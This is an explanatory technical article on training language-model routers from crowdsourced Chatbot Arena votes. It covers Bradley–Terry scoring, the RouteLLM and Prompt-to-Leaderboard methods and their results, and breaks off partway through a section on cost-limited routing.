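# Training language model routers on crowdsourced arena preference votes

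## What a model router is and how arena votes are collected and scored

A model router is a program that reads a prompt and picks the language model that will answer it, before any model has written an answer. The models it can pick from are its routing pool. Developers build routers because language models differ greatly in price, but the cheap ones answer many prompts about as well as the expensive ones. Some routers are trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and became Arena in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*.

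LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update by the research group that started the site, includes a sample prompt from a visitor who asked for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs. A router could send it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a median cost of about one cent per task, or to Claude Fable 5.1 in its Max setting, at 46 cents. Arena (2026) gives both costs on its text leaderboard of 22 November, which scores the models at 1,498 and 1,502. Voters rate the two models almost equally overall, but they might clearly prefer one on this prompt. The router has to estimate from the prompt alone how likely the expensive model's answer is to beat the cheap one's, since neither answer exists yet.

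Such an estimate is possible only if the gap in quality between two models depends on the kind of prompt. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that it did for GPT-4 and the open model Llama-2-70b-chat. Both models answered 30 prompts from each of several topics, and GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. These percentages are rough, with only 30 prompts per topic, and they reflect a language model's judgments rather than users' votes. Still, the difference is large enough that a router could have saved money by sending requests for film recommendations to Llama, with little loss of quality.

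Routing differs from two related techniques because a router chooses a model before any answer is generated. A reward model scores a prompt together with an answer that a language model has already produced, whereas a router's input is the prompt alone. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *RouteLLM*, which presents a method for learning from votes when to call the stronger of two models. They point out that the router must therefore estimate both the difficulty of the prompt and the abilities of models that have not yet answered it. Systems that score finished answers can avoid this estimate, but they need more model calls. LLM-Blender, for example, queries several models every time and then selects the best response.

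A cascade tries models in sequence, starting with a cheap one and moving to a more expensive one if a check suggests the answer is poor. This costs little when the prompt is easy, but on a hard prompt the user waits for the failed attempt and the check as well as the final answer, and all three add to the cost. In their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) call the router's decision "pre-generation" and note that working systems often combine it with later checks. Routers that learn from arena votes are generally pre-generation routers.

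### How a battle produces a vote

A battle is one arena comparison, and the visitor always writes the prompt. The site samples two models and shows their answers side by side without names. If the visitor cannot decide after one exchange, they can continue the conversation with the same pair until one model is clearly better. They then vote by choosing one of four options: the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or both are bad. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site reveals both names after the vote and samples new models for the next response.

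According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the ranking. This keeps a model's reputation from influencing the result. A response can still reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's maker, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that contained the name of a model or company.

LMArena shows new models more often than others to gather votes on them quickly, and also favors high-ranking models because visitors want to try them. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* let developers enter unreleased models under code names, but require every battle to include at least one publicly available model. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard under these rules.

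In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a second source. It had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor normally talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly sampled models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles include the earlier conversation and tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Arena discards battles that visitors skip, so every remaining vote is a choice between A and B. Arena found that the votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. It corrected its scores by adding a term for each bias to the calculation. This does not change the votes, so anyone who trains a router on the raw records would have to repeat the correction.

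### Who votes, and on what

By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across all its arenas, which also compare images, video and web applications. AI Engineer dates these figures to June. They amount to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although many of those conversations were direct chats that offered no vote.

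LMArena does not pay its voters. It sees this as a strength because people vote on prompts they care about, and it tells visitors they need not vote when they are unsure. It describes its community as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Chiang and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They expected mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models, and warned that prompts typed into a public chat page may not resemble those in business or specialist use. This matters for a router because it may serve a company whose customers write quite different prompts.

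Chiang and colleagues also give the most detailed description of the prompts, though it dates from January 2024, when the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. English made up 77% of conversations and Chinese 5%. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, and the average prompt had 95 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A clustering program sorted the prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest topic held only 1% of them. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, 5.5% of all prompts qualified, while its older and looser "hard" category included about a third.

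### From votes to Arena scores

With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so nine million votes would come to about a hundred per pair even if the site spread them evenly. It cannot do so, because a model retired in 2023 never met one released in 2026. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gets round the problem by giving each competitor a single coefficient, usually written ξ, and making its chance of winning depend only on the difference between two coefficients:

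$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

The difference ξ_A − ξ_B is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so equal coefficients give a probability of one half. Adding the same number to every coefficient changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Two models that were never paired in a vote still receive comparable coefficients if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

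Arena estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values under which the actual votes are most probable. The basic calculation uses only the names of the two models and the winner of each battle, not the prompt or the answers. These three fields are all that is loaded in the example LMArena published with Arena-Rank, the software behind the leaderboard. An extended version adds measured features of the answers, which Arena uses for style control, a correction for factors such as length and formatting.

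The formula allows only a win for one model or the other, but voters can also choose a tie or mark both answers as bad. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The labels that Ong and colleagues use for routing record a win for either side or a tie, with no separate value for two bad answers. Someone building a router might well want to know when both models failed, because in that case the expensive model was not worth its price and the cheap one was no use either.

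Until December 2023, the site scored models with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and therefore gives recent games more weight. That suits chess because players improve or decline, but most language models stay the same after release. LMSYS also had the full history of battles, so it had no reason to let their order affect the scores. Switching to the current method made the ratings more stable and the margins of error more accurate. Arena also reweights battles in the regression so that showing some models more often than others does not distort their scores.

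For display, Arena converts the coefficients to a scale that resembles chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and calls it "purely cosmetic". The factor of 400 goes with powers of 10, as the blogger realcwl sets out, and not with the powers of e in the formula above. For coefficients in natural logarithms the equivalent factor is 400 divided by ln 10, or about 174. In terms of Arena scores S, the probability becomes:

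$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1,527 points, 25 more than Claude Fable 5.2, which has 1,502. Dividing −25 by 400 gives −0.0625, and 10 to that power is about 0.866, so the probability that Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Fable 5.2 is 1/1.866, or about 53.6%. If ties are left out, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about that share of their battles. If ties count as half a win, 53.6% is its share of wins plus half the share of ties. Claude Fable 5.2 has the lower score but costs more, at a median of 24 cents per task against 5 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon, so a router cannot use price to stand in for voters' preferences.

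Lower-scored models should also win some battles when the gap is larger. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena presents as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price, has 1,436 points, 91 fewer than the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. By the same formula, it should still win about 37% of decided battles between the two. If those wins fall on recognisable kinds of prompt, a router can send such prompts to the cheap model without losing votes. If they come from differences in taste between visitors, a router can't learn to predict them from the prompt. Arena scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because each model has one coefficient for all prompts. A program that chose by Arena score alone would pick the same model every time, so a router needs a win probability that changes with the prompt.

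### Votes and the other kinds of training label

The arena's records are useful for learning such a probability because they contain prompts that people really wrote, along with a verdict on two models' answers to each. They also cover hundreds of models, which a single research group could hardly afford to test. Most usefully, they include requests with no correct answer to check against, such as a travel itinerary or a poem, because a visitor can still say which of two attempts is better. The arena's own researchers saw the opportunity early, and Arena's *How It Works* lists two vote-based methods, RouteLLM and Prompt-to-Leaderboard, among its research papers.

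Votes are one of three kinds of training label for routers. Another is the golden label, which comes from checking answers against a known correct one. Ong and colleagues made golden labels by comparing a strong and a weak model's answers with the answer key for about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Golden labels measure correctness directly, but they require an answer key, which doesn't exist for much of what people ask a chatbot.

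A judge label comes from a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. Ong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare its own answers with those of the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, and gathered about 120,000 labels for around $700. Judge labels are cheap and work on open-ended prompts, but a router trained on them can learn the judge's biases. GPT-4 also wrote half the answers it judged. Ong and colleagues followed published advice for reducing GPT-4's bias as a judge. They raise a similar objection to Zooter, a router that learns from a reward model's scores and can inherit any biases that model acquired in training.

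Human votes avoid the machine judge, but they can't replace golden labels. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method called Meta-Router, which treats golden labels as scarce and reliable and preference comparisons as plentiful but biased, and tries to correct for the bias during training. A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, but not why. The visitor who wanted to write software with fewer bugs may have chosen an answer for its sounder advice, its clearer headings or its friendlier tone, and the recorded vote would be the same. LMArena itself lists tone, formatting and emotional resonance, alongside helpfulness, as components of preference. A router trained only on votes will favour the model whose answers people are likely to prefer on a given kind of prompt, which may not be the model most likely to be right if people voted for tone or formatting.

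## RouteLLM: learning from votes when to call the stronger model

On 1 July 2024, Ong and colleagues released RouteLLM, a method for choosing between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes it as the most prominent routing method based on preference data. Ong and colleagues mainly tested it with a version of GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They estimated average prices of $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral, so sending a prompt to Mixtral instead of GPT-4 saves about 99% of the cost of answering it.

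### From battles to training records

Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 battles from Chatbot Arena. They held out 5,000 for validation and removed prompts shorter than 16 characters, which left about 65,000 comparisons between 64 models. The length rule removes greetings and stray keystrokes, but also short questions such as "What is 2 + 2?" (14 characters), which a cheap model is likely to answer as well as an expensive one. The rule probably affects Chinese prompts most, because 16 Chinese characters can hold a whole question. Chinese makes up 3.1% of the remaining conversations, compared with 5% in Chatbot Arena's own count from January 2024, though the two samples differ.

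The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so the 65,000 comparisons average about 32 per pair. With 32 votes, even the overall win rate between two models has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and a router has to predict how that rate changes from prompt to prompt. Ong and colleagues therefore grouped the models into ten tiers by Arena score, using an algorithm that keeps the scores within each tier as close together as possible. They called the top two tiers strong and the third tier weak. The strong group has seven models, including four versions of GPT-4, Mistral Medium and Claude 1. The weak group has 17, including Mixtral 8x7B, Llama-2-70b-chat, Claude 2.1 and several versions of GPT-3.5. Votes from all 119 pairs of a strong and a weak model can then be pooled to learn when a strong model beats a weak one.

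Because the models are pooled into tiers, the router doesn't learn about particular models. A battle that GPT-4 lost to Mixtral gets the same label as one that Claude 1 lost to GPT-3.5. If Mixtral is unusually good at one kind of prompt, the other 16 weak models will dilute the evidence for it. Votes determine which models count as strong, as well as which model won each battle. Claude 1 is in the strong group while its successors, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, are in the weak one, because voters gave the older model a higher score. The scheme also assumes that the strong models are the expensive ones. That was a fair assumption for GPT-4 and Mixtral, but by November 2026 the model at the top of the leaderboard cost less than some of those below it.

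It is unclear how many battles the routers learned from. Ong and colleagues define the dataset as outcomes of battles between a strong and a weak model, which would exclude battles between two strong models and every battle involving the seven lower tiers. But they also describe 1,500 added golden labels as less than 2% of the training data, which requires more than 73,000 other records. Zhang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, give a much lower figure of 12,247 arena samples for RouteLLM. If the lower figure is right, the larger predictors had very little training data.

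Ong and colleagues then discarded the models' answers, which a router never sees, and kept only the prompt and the winner. But the answers are the only evidence of why a visitor voted as they did. Without them, nobody can check whether the winning answer was correct or adjust for differences in length or formatting, so any checks or adjustments have to be made before the answers are discarded.

A vote also compares only one answer from each model. A language model's output is partly random, so a second answer to the same prompt can be better or worse. Suppose the strong model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the weak model 60% of the time. If the attempts are independent, only the strong model is right in 32% of battles (0.8 × 0.4), and only the weak model is right in 12% (0.2 × 0.6). Even a visitor who always recognised the correct answer would vote for the weak model in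 12 of every 44 battles with exactly one correct answer.

This adds noise to the labels without biasing them. People who use the router also get a single answer, so it makes sense to predict the chance of winning a single comparison. But averaging out the noise takes many votes on similar prompts, and RouteLLM has few votes for any one kind of prompt.

### The training objective and the threshold

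Each of RouteLLM's routers contains a predictor that estimates the probability that the strong model will beat the weak one on a prompt q. Training chooses the predictor's parameters, θ, to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(q,\,l)} \log P_{\theta}(l \mid q)$$

Here l is the outcome of a battle, which is a win for the strong model, a win for the weak model or a tie. When an outcome happens, the sum loses 0.1 if the predictor gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the predictor gave it a probability of 0.1. A predictor that agreed perfectly with the voters would get the best possible value, even on prompts where the voters chose a wrong answer.

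A threshold α between 0 and 1 turns the prediction into a decision:

$$R^{\alpha}(q) = \begin{cases} \text{strong model} & \text{if } P_{\theta}(\text{strong wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha \\ \text{weak model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A high threshold saves money because fewer prompts go to the stronger model. The operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining the predictor.

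In practice, the threshold is hard to interpret as a probability. In their software documentation, Ong and colleagues recommend setting it using a sample of real prompts and a target share of calls to the strong model. For the matrix factorization router, they find that a threshold of 0.188 sends 20% of a set of arena prompts to the strong model. The router therefore gave GPT-4 a less than 19% chance of winning on each of the other 80%. That is implausibly low for a model two tiers above Mixtral, unless ties were extremely common. The predictions are more useful for ranking prompts by how much they need the strong model.

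The threshold rule needs only a ranking of prompts. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) from discrimination (the ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones). If a router's predictions are rescaled without changing their order, and the threshold is reset to match, each prompt still goes to the same model as before.

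Their example of the opposite case has a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, an expensive one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that predicts 0.90 for the cheap model on every prompt. The router is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish the prompts the cheap model will get wrong from the rest. To reach 98% accuracy, it must send 89% of prompts to the expensive model, which leaves almost no saving. So for a router trained on votes, a bias that raised every prediction by the same amount would do no harm, but a bias that was larger for some kinds of prompt would put the prompts in the wrong order.

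### Four ways to predict the winner

Ong and colleagues built four predictors, ranging from a weighted average of past votes to a language model with eight billion parameters. The two simplest first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when the directions are identical.

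**Similarity-weighted ranking** fits the Bradley–Terry model afresh for each new prompt and gives more weight to votes on similar prompts. For a new prompt q and a training prompt q′, the similarity and the weight are:

$$S(q,q') = \frac{\cos(q,q')}{\max_{s}\cos(q',q_s)}, \qquad \omega' = 10^{\,1+S(q,q')}$$

The denominator is the highest similarity that q′ has to any prompt in the training data. The router then finds the two coefficients, one for the strong group and one for the weak group, that best fit the weighted votes. If a higher coefficient means a better model, as it does on the leaderboard, the predicted probability is:

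$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_w-\xi_s}}$$

Ong and colleagues write the exponent the other way round, as ξ_s − ξ_w, so that a better strong model would seem to win less often. This looks like a slip, since their matrix factorization formula has the usual sign. They use the same expression to fit the coefficients and to make the prediction, so the slip would reverse the coefficients' signs without changing any routing decision.

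A training prompt with a similarity of 1 gets a weight of 100, only ten times the weight of one with a similarity of 0. If 100 of 65,000 training prompts matched the new prompt perfectly and the rest were unrelated, those 100 would carry only 1.5% of the total weight. The prediction therefore stays close to the overall average for every prompt, and the router has to rank prompts by small differences that noise in individual votes can easily distort.

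**Matrix factorization** comes from recommendation systems, which use it to predict how a viewer will rate a film from the ratings that other viewers gave to other films. Here the models take the place of the films and the prompts take the place of the viewers. The predictor gives each model M a score δ on each prompt q, and the difference between two scores determines the probability of a win:

$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) = \sigma\big(\delta(M_s,q)-\delta(M_w,q)\big)$$

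$$\delta(M,q) = w_2^{\top}\big(v_M \odot (W_1^{\top}v_q+b)\big)$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The vector v_q is the prompt's embedding, and v_M is a list of numbers that the predictor learns for the model. Multiplying the embedding by the matrix W₁ and adding the constants b produces a shorter list, the same length as v_M. The predictor then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙) and adds up the products, weighted by w₂. One entry might come to represent programming, for example, and models that tend to win battles about code would then have a high number there. The constants b contribute the same amount to a model's score on every prompt. Without the embedding's contribution, the method would reduce to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with one fixed coefficient per model.

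The two remaining predictors take the text of the prompt directly as input. One is BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt to classify text. It represents the prompt as a single vector, from which a final layer computes the probability that the strong model wins. The other is Llama 3 8B, a much larger model that can generate text. Ong and colleagues added the possible outcomes of a battle to its vocabulary as extra tokens and trained it to predict the right one from the prompt. They trained all the parameters of both models.

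All four routers are cheap to run compared with GPT-4. Similarity-weighted ranking is the most expensive because it solves a new regression for each prompt. It handled about three prompts per second and added roughly 0.4% to the cost of a GPT-4 answer. Matrix factorization handled 155 prompts per second and cost less than a tenth as much per prompt as similarity-weighted ranking.

### How RouteLLM measures success

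A router's answers normally have an average quality somewhere between those of its weak and its strong model. The performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses this as a share of the distance between them, where r is the average score on a test:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{r(\text{router})-r(\text{weak})}{r(\text{strong})-r(\text{weak})}$$

A router that always calls the strong model has a PGR of 1 but saves nothing, so a single value is not informative. Ong and colleagues vary the threshold until the router calls the strong model for 10% of prompts, 20%, and so on, and then average the PGR over ten such shares. The result is the average performance gap recovered (APGR), an approximation of the area under the curve of PGR against c, the share of strong calls:

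$$\text{APGR} = \int_0^1 \text{PGR}\; dc$$

A router that sends prompts to the strong model at random recovers about 30% of the performance gap when it sends 30% of them and about 70% when it sends 70%, so its APGR is about 0.5. A higher value means the router sends the strong model prompts on which that model helps more than usual, and a value clearly below 0.5 means it sends prompts on which the model helps less.

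The call-performance threshold (CPT) is a more practical measure. CPT(50%) is the smallest share of prompts that must go to the strong model to recover half the gap, and CPT(80%) is the share needed to recover four fifths of it. Lower values are better. Despite its name, CPT has no direct connection with the threshold α.

These measures are stricter than the one Ong and colleagues emphasise, the share of GPT-4's performance that a router retains. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, GPT-4 scored 9.3, and a router that recovered half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 scored 8.8, or 95% of GPT-4's score. But Mixtral alone must then have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that such percentages have a clear meaning only if the scale has a stable zero point, and MT Bench's ratings run from 1 to 10.

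### Results with GPT-4 and Mixtral

Ong and colleagues tested the routers on MT Bench, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and on GSM8K, a collection of more than 1,000 primary-school maths problems. They first trained each predictor on votes alone. They then trained it again with either about 1,500 golden labels from MMLU's validation questions or about 120,000 judge labels from GPT-4. These are the APGR values:

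| Test and training data | Similarity-weighted ranking | Matrix factorization | BERT | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench, votes only | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.391 | 0.573 |
| MT Bench, votes and judge labels | 0.759 | 0.802 | 0.751 | 0.679 |
| MMLU, votes only | 0.473 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| MMLU, votes and golden labels | 0.603 | 0.597 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| GSM8K, votes only | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.438 | 0.461 |
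| GSM8K, votes and judge labels | 0.568 | 0.565 | 0.531 | 0.622 |

With votes alone, three of the four predictors beat random routing on MT Bench, and the fourth, BERT, did worse. Matrix factorization recovered half the gap by calling GPT-4 for 25% of the questions, where random routing needed 49%. To recover 80% of the gap, it had to call GPT-4 for 74% of the questions, only slightly fewer than the 78% for random routing. Ong and colleagues attribute the weak results of BERT and Llama 3 8B to large predictors having too little data. This explanation fits BERT better than Llama, whose score of 0.573 is almost the same as the 0.580 of the much smaller matrix factorization router.

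MT Bench is also a small test. Zhang and colleagues retrained the two simplest predictors on arena votes and found no advantage over random routing.

Routers trained on votes alone learned nothing useful for the tests with checkable answers. Their four APGR values on MMLU average 0.50, the same as random routing, and with 14,042 questions this is unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K, all four routers did slightly worse than random.

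Adding other labels helped every predictor on every test. On MMLU, adding only 1,500 golden labels raised APGR to between 0.572 and 0.603. The labeled questions came from the same exam as the test, with about 26 for each of its 57 subjects, which may have been enough for a router to learn which subjects Mixtral fell behind in. With judge labels, matrix factorization recovered half the gap on MT Bench by sending only 13% of the questions to GPT-4, and 80% of the gap by sending 31%.

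Ong and colleagues present the 13% as a cost saving of 3.66 times over random routing, which needed 49% of calls to reach the same score. By the same method, their best savings were 1.49 times on GSM8K and 1.41 times on MMLU.

The routers trained with judge labels also worked for models that were not used in their training. Ong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 and Mixtral with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and then with the large and small versions of Llama 3.1, without retraining the routers. On MT Bench, APGR ranged from 0.656 to 0.772 for the Claude pair and from 0.673 to 0.767 for the Llama pair. The routers had evidently learned something about which questions are hard for weaker models in general, as one would hope from training on tiers. However, this evidence comes from the same 160 questions, and Ong and colleagues did not report results for the new pairs on MMLU or GSM8K.

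### Why votes alone failed on MMLU and GSM8K

Ong and colleagues blame unfamiliar prompts. Visitors to a chat site seldom type in multiple-choice exam questions, so a router trained on their prompts gets few examples of them. To measure familiarity, they found the most similar training prompt for each test question and averaged these similarities over the test. With the arena prompts as training data, the average was 0.608 for MT Bench, 0.493 for GSM8K and 0.482 for MMLU. The routers did best on MT Bench, which fits this explanation. Judge labels raised the similarity to 0.653 for MT Bench and 0.534 for GSM8K, while golden labels raised it to 0.568 for MMLU, and the routers improved each time.

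The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only three tests. GSM8K was slightly more similar to the training data than MMLU, yet three of the four predictors did worse on it. The similarity measure counts only the closest training prompt for each question, so adding data can never lower it. A rise in similarity after adding 120,000 prompts is therefore weak evidence that similarity caused the improvement.

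The votes may instead have rewarded something other than correctness. MMLU and GSM8K check answers against a key. On MT Bench, a language model rates open-ended answers, and its ratings, like visitors' votes, may favor clear layout or a helpful tone. A router could then learn from votes which prompts bring out the qualities people like in a strong model's answers, without learning which questions Mixtral gets wrong. That would explain why routers trained on the votes beat random routing on MT Bench but failed on MMLU and GSM8K.

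The results fit both explanations because the two tests with unfamiliar prompts are also the two that measure correctness. No test combined arena-like prompts with checked answers, or exam questions with human votes. The added labels don't separate the explanations either. The golden labels gave the routers both exam questions and correct verdicts on them, so either could have produced the improvement. These labels also compared the strong and weak models directly, whereas the votes compared whole tiers. Ong and colleagues tested golden labels only on MMLU and judge labels only on MT Bench and GSM8K, so the two kinds of label can't be compared on the same test.

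Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, describe the problem in general terms. They write m(q) for the strong model's expected advantage on a prompt according to golden labels, and η(q) for its expected advantage according to preferences. The bias in the preferences is the difference:

$$\Delta(q) = m(q)-\eta(q)$$

Estimating Δ for a type of prompt requires both golden labels and votes on prompts of that type. If the golden labels cover only exam questions and the votes cover only everyday requests, the data can't show how the two kinds of label would differ on the same prompt. RouteLLM's training data come close to this case.

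Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the prompts overlapped. They used 5,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test for which physicians wrote scoring guides, and routed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5-mini scored the answers with the physicians' guides to produce golden labels. It also compared the answers without the guides, acting as a medical expert, to produce preference labels. The researchers split the conversations at random 100 times and gave the router 100 to 1,000 golden labels, plus preference labels for the remaining training prompts.

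Training a router on a mix of golden and preference labels, as in RouteLLM, gave little improvement over random routing, even with a relatively large number of golden labels. Estimating Δ first and using it to correct the preference labels worked better, especially when golden labels were scarce.

The training and test conversations came from the same collection, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain that result. Biased labels can therefore spoil a router by themselves. The preferences in this experiment came from a language model judging medical answers, not from website visitors, so the experiment doesn't show that biased labels spoiled the routers in RouteLLM.

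It may also seem to conflict with RouteLLM's results, where simply adding golden labels worked well. The results probably differ because RouteLLM's golden labels covered exam questions, and few votes concerned similar prompts, so few could contradict those labels. In the HealthBench experiment, the preference labels covered the same kinds of prompt as the golden labels and greatly outnumbered them.

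### GPT-4 as both teacher and examiner

The largest improvement in the results, on MT Bench, came from training with judge labels produced by GPT-4, which is also MT Bench's standard judge. Ong and colleagues say only that a language model judged their test. If it was GPT-4, a router could score well by learning GPT-4's preferences, including any preference for its own answers.

The GSM8K results suggest that the routers learned more than GPT-4's taste. A maths problem has one correct answer, whatever GPT-4 thinks of the explanation, and the same judge labels raised the best APGR on GSM8K from 0.475 to 0.622. The routers must therefore have learned at least something from the labels about which questions Mixtral gets wrong. But averaged over the four predictors, APGR rose more on MT Bench (by 0.21) than on GSM8K (by 0.11). Shared taste could explain the difference, but MT Bench questions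 are also more like the prompts in the training data, which could explain it too.

The judge labels also affect what later users mean by RouteLLM, because the example configuration in Ong and colleagues' software uses routers trained on both arena votes and GPT-4's labels. Their training data combines about 65,000 human votes with 120,000 GPT-4 labels, so nearly two thirds of the verdicts came from GPT-4.

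## Prompt-to-Leaderboard and Max: choosing among many models from votes

RouteLLM chooses between two models, and its training data describe groups of models rather than individual ones. By early 2025 Chatbot Arena had collected enough votes for a more ambitious method. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (P2L), Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and score each of 130 models, producing a leaderboard for that prompt. A router can then pick the available model with the highest score.

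Fitting the Bradley–Terry model only to votes on one kind of prompt gives a ranking for that kind, but narrow topics have too few votes for the ranking to be stable. Requests for SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of arena prompts, and Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. The arena would therefore need at least 500,000 votes across all subjects to rank models on SQL, and far more for a narrower topic such as joining two tables.

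### A leaderboard for every prompt

P2L keeps the formula behind the leaderboard but lets each model's coefficient ξ depend on the prompt q:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid q) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_B(q)-\xi_A(q)}}$$

A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token. Frick and colleagues replaced that layer with one that has a single output for each ranked model, then trained the result to make the recorded votes as likely as possible, using each vote once. They built six versions, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, from small open models (SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5) and trained them on up to 1.5 million votes.

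The 130 models form 8,385 pairs, so 1.5 million votes average about 179 per pair, compared with 32 in RouteLLM's data. P2L also makes better use of each vote and does not need to sort models into tiers. A battle between two models on an SQL prompt adjusts their two coefficients and changes how the network represents SQL prompts, which affects its predictions for the other 128 models.

The operator can remove models from the routing pool at any time by ignoring their coefficients. Adding a model is harder, because a new model needs its own output and enough votes to train that output.

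Like RouteLLM, P2L learns from the prompt, the names of the two models and the vote, but not the models' answers. If voters like how a model formats its stories, that raises the model's coefficient for prompts that ask for stories. Frick and colleagues do not report adjusting the training votes for style.

P2L does use the "both bad" votes that RouteLLM's labels leave out. Frick and colleagues make room for them by imagining a "bad" model whose coefficient is always zero. They also add a number λ, which depends on the prompt and makes ties more likely as it grows. With φ standing for e to the power of a model's coefficient, the probabilities are:

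$$P(A \text{ wins})=\frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A+\lambda\varphi_B+1},\qquad P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+\varphi_A+\varphi_B}$$

Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. At λ = 1, its minimum, the probability of a tie is zero. Frick and colleagues call this the grounded Rao–Kupper model, after two statisticians who developed a way to model ties in 1967.

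If λ is 1.5 and φ is 3 for model A and 1 for model B, A wins 54.5% of votes, B wins 15.4%, 10.1% are ties, and visitors reject both answers in the remaining 20%. On a much harder prompt, both values of φ might be ten times smaller. Their ratio would still be three to one, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give A a 75% chance of beating B on either prompt. But under the grounded model, visitors would reject both answers to the harder prompt 71.4% of the time, and A would win only 20.7%. A router can use these probabilities to recognise a prompt on which even the better model will probably fail.

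Frick and colleagues also convert the coefficients into a rough measure of how reliably a model's answers meet the voter's minimum standard. On arithmetic, the largest version, P2L-7B, rates GPT-4o-mini at 23.5% and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, at 90.4%. On suspenseful horror stories, it rates them at 81.0% and 77.1%. Votes on arithmetic therefore seem to carry a good deal of information about correctness. But voters apply their own standards, and a voter who misses an arithmetic mistake has no reason to mark the answer as bad.

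Frick and colleagues tested how well P2L predicts votes on 41,507 held-back votes on 34 models. They measured the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual vote. The ordinary leaderboard did somewhat better than assigning equal odds to every outcome. The best version of P2L improved on the leaderboard by several times that amount, and both larger networks and more votes reduced the loss.

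Some of this improvement may be useless for routing. Predicting two outcomes at 50% each gives a loss of 0.69, and all the losses in the experiment are well above that, so the held-out votes must include ties and "both bad" votes. A predictor can lower its loss on those by recognising prompts that most models answer badly, which doesn't help it choose between models.

### Routing with and without a cost limit

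Without a cost limit, the router picks the model with the highest coefficient for the prompt. With a limit, it may have to pick at random between models, using probabilities that keep the expected cost within the budget. Frick and colleagues find these probabilities with a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are weighted sums.

The calculation needs a set of opponents to measure the router against. Let u be the share of battles against each opponent a. The expected win rate of model m on prompt q is then:

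$$w_m(q)=\sum_a u_a\,\sigma\big(\xi_m(q)-\xi_a(q)\big)$$

As before, σ turns a difference between coefficients into a probability. If model m costs c_m and the budget is C, the router chooses the probabilities π by solving:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_m \pi_m\, w_m(q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m \pi_m c_m\le C,\quad \sum_m \pi_m=1,\quad \pi_m\ge 0$$

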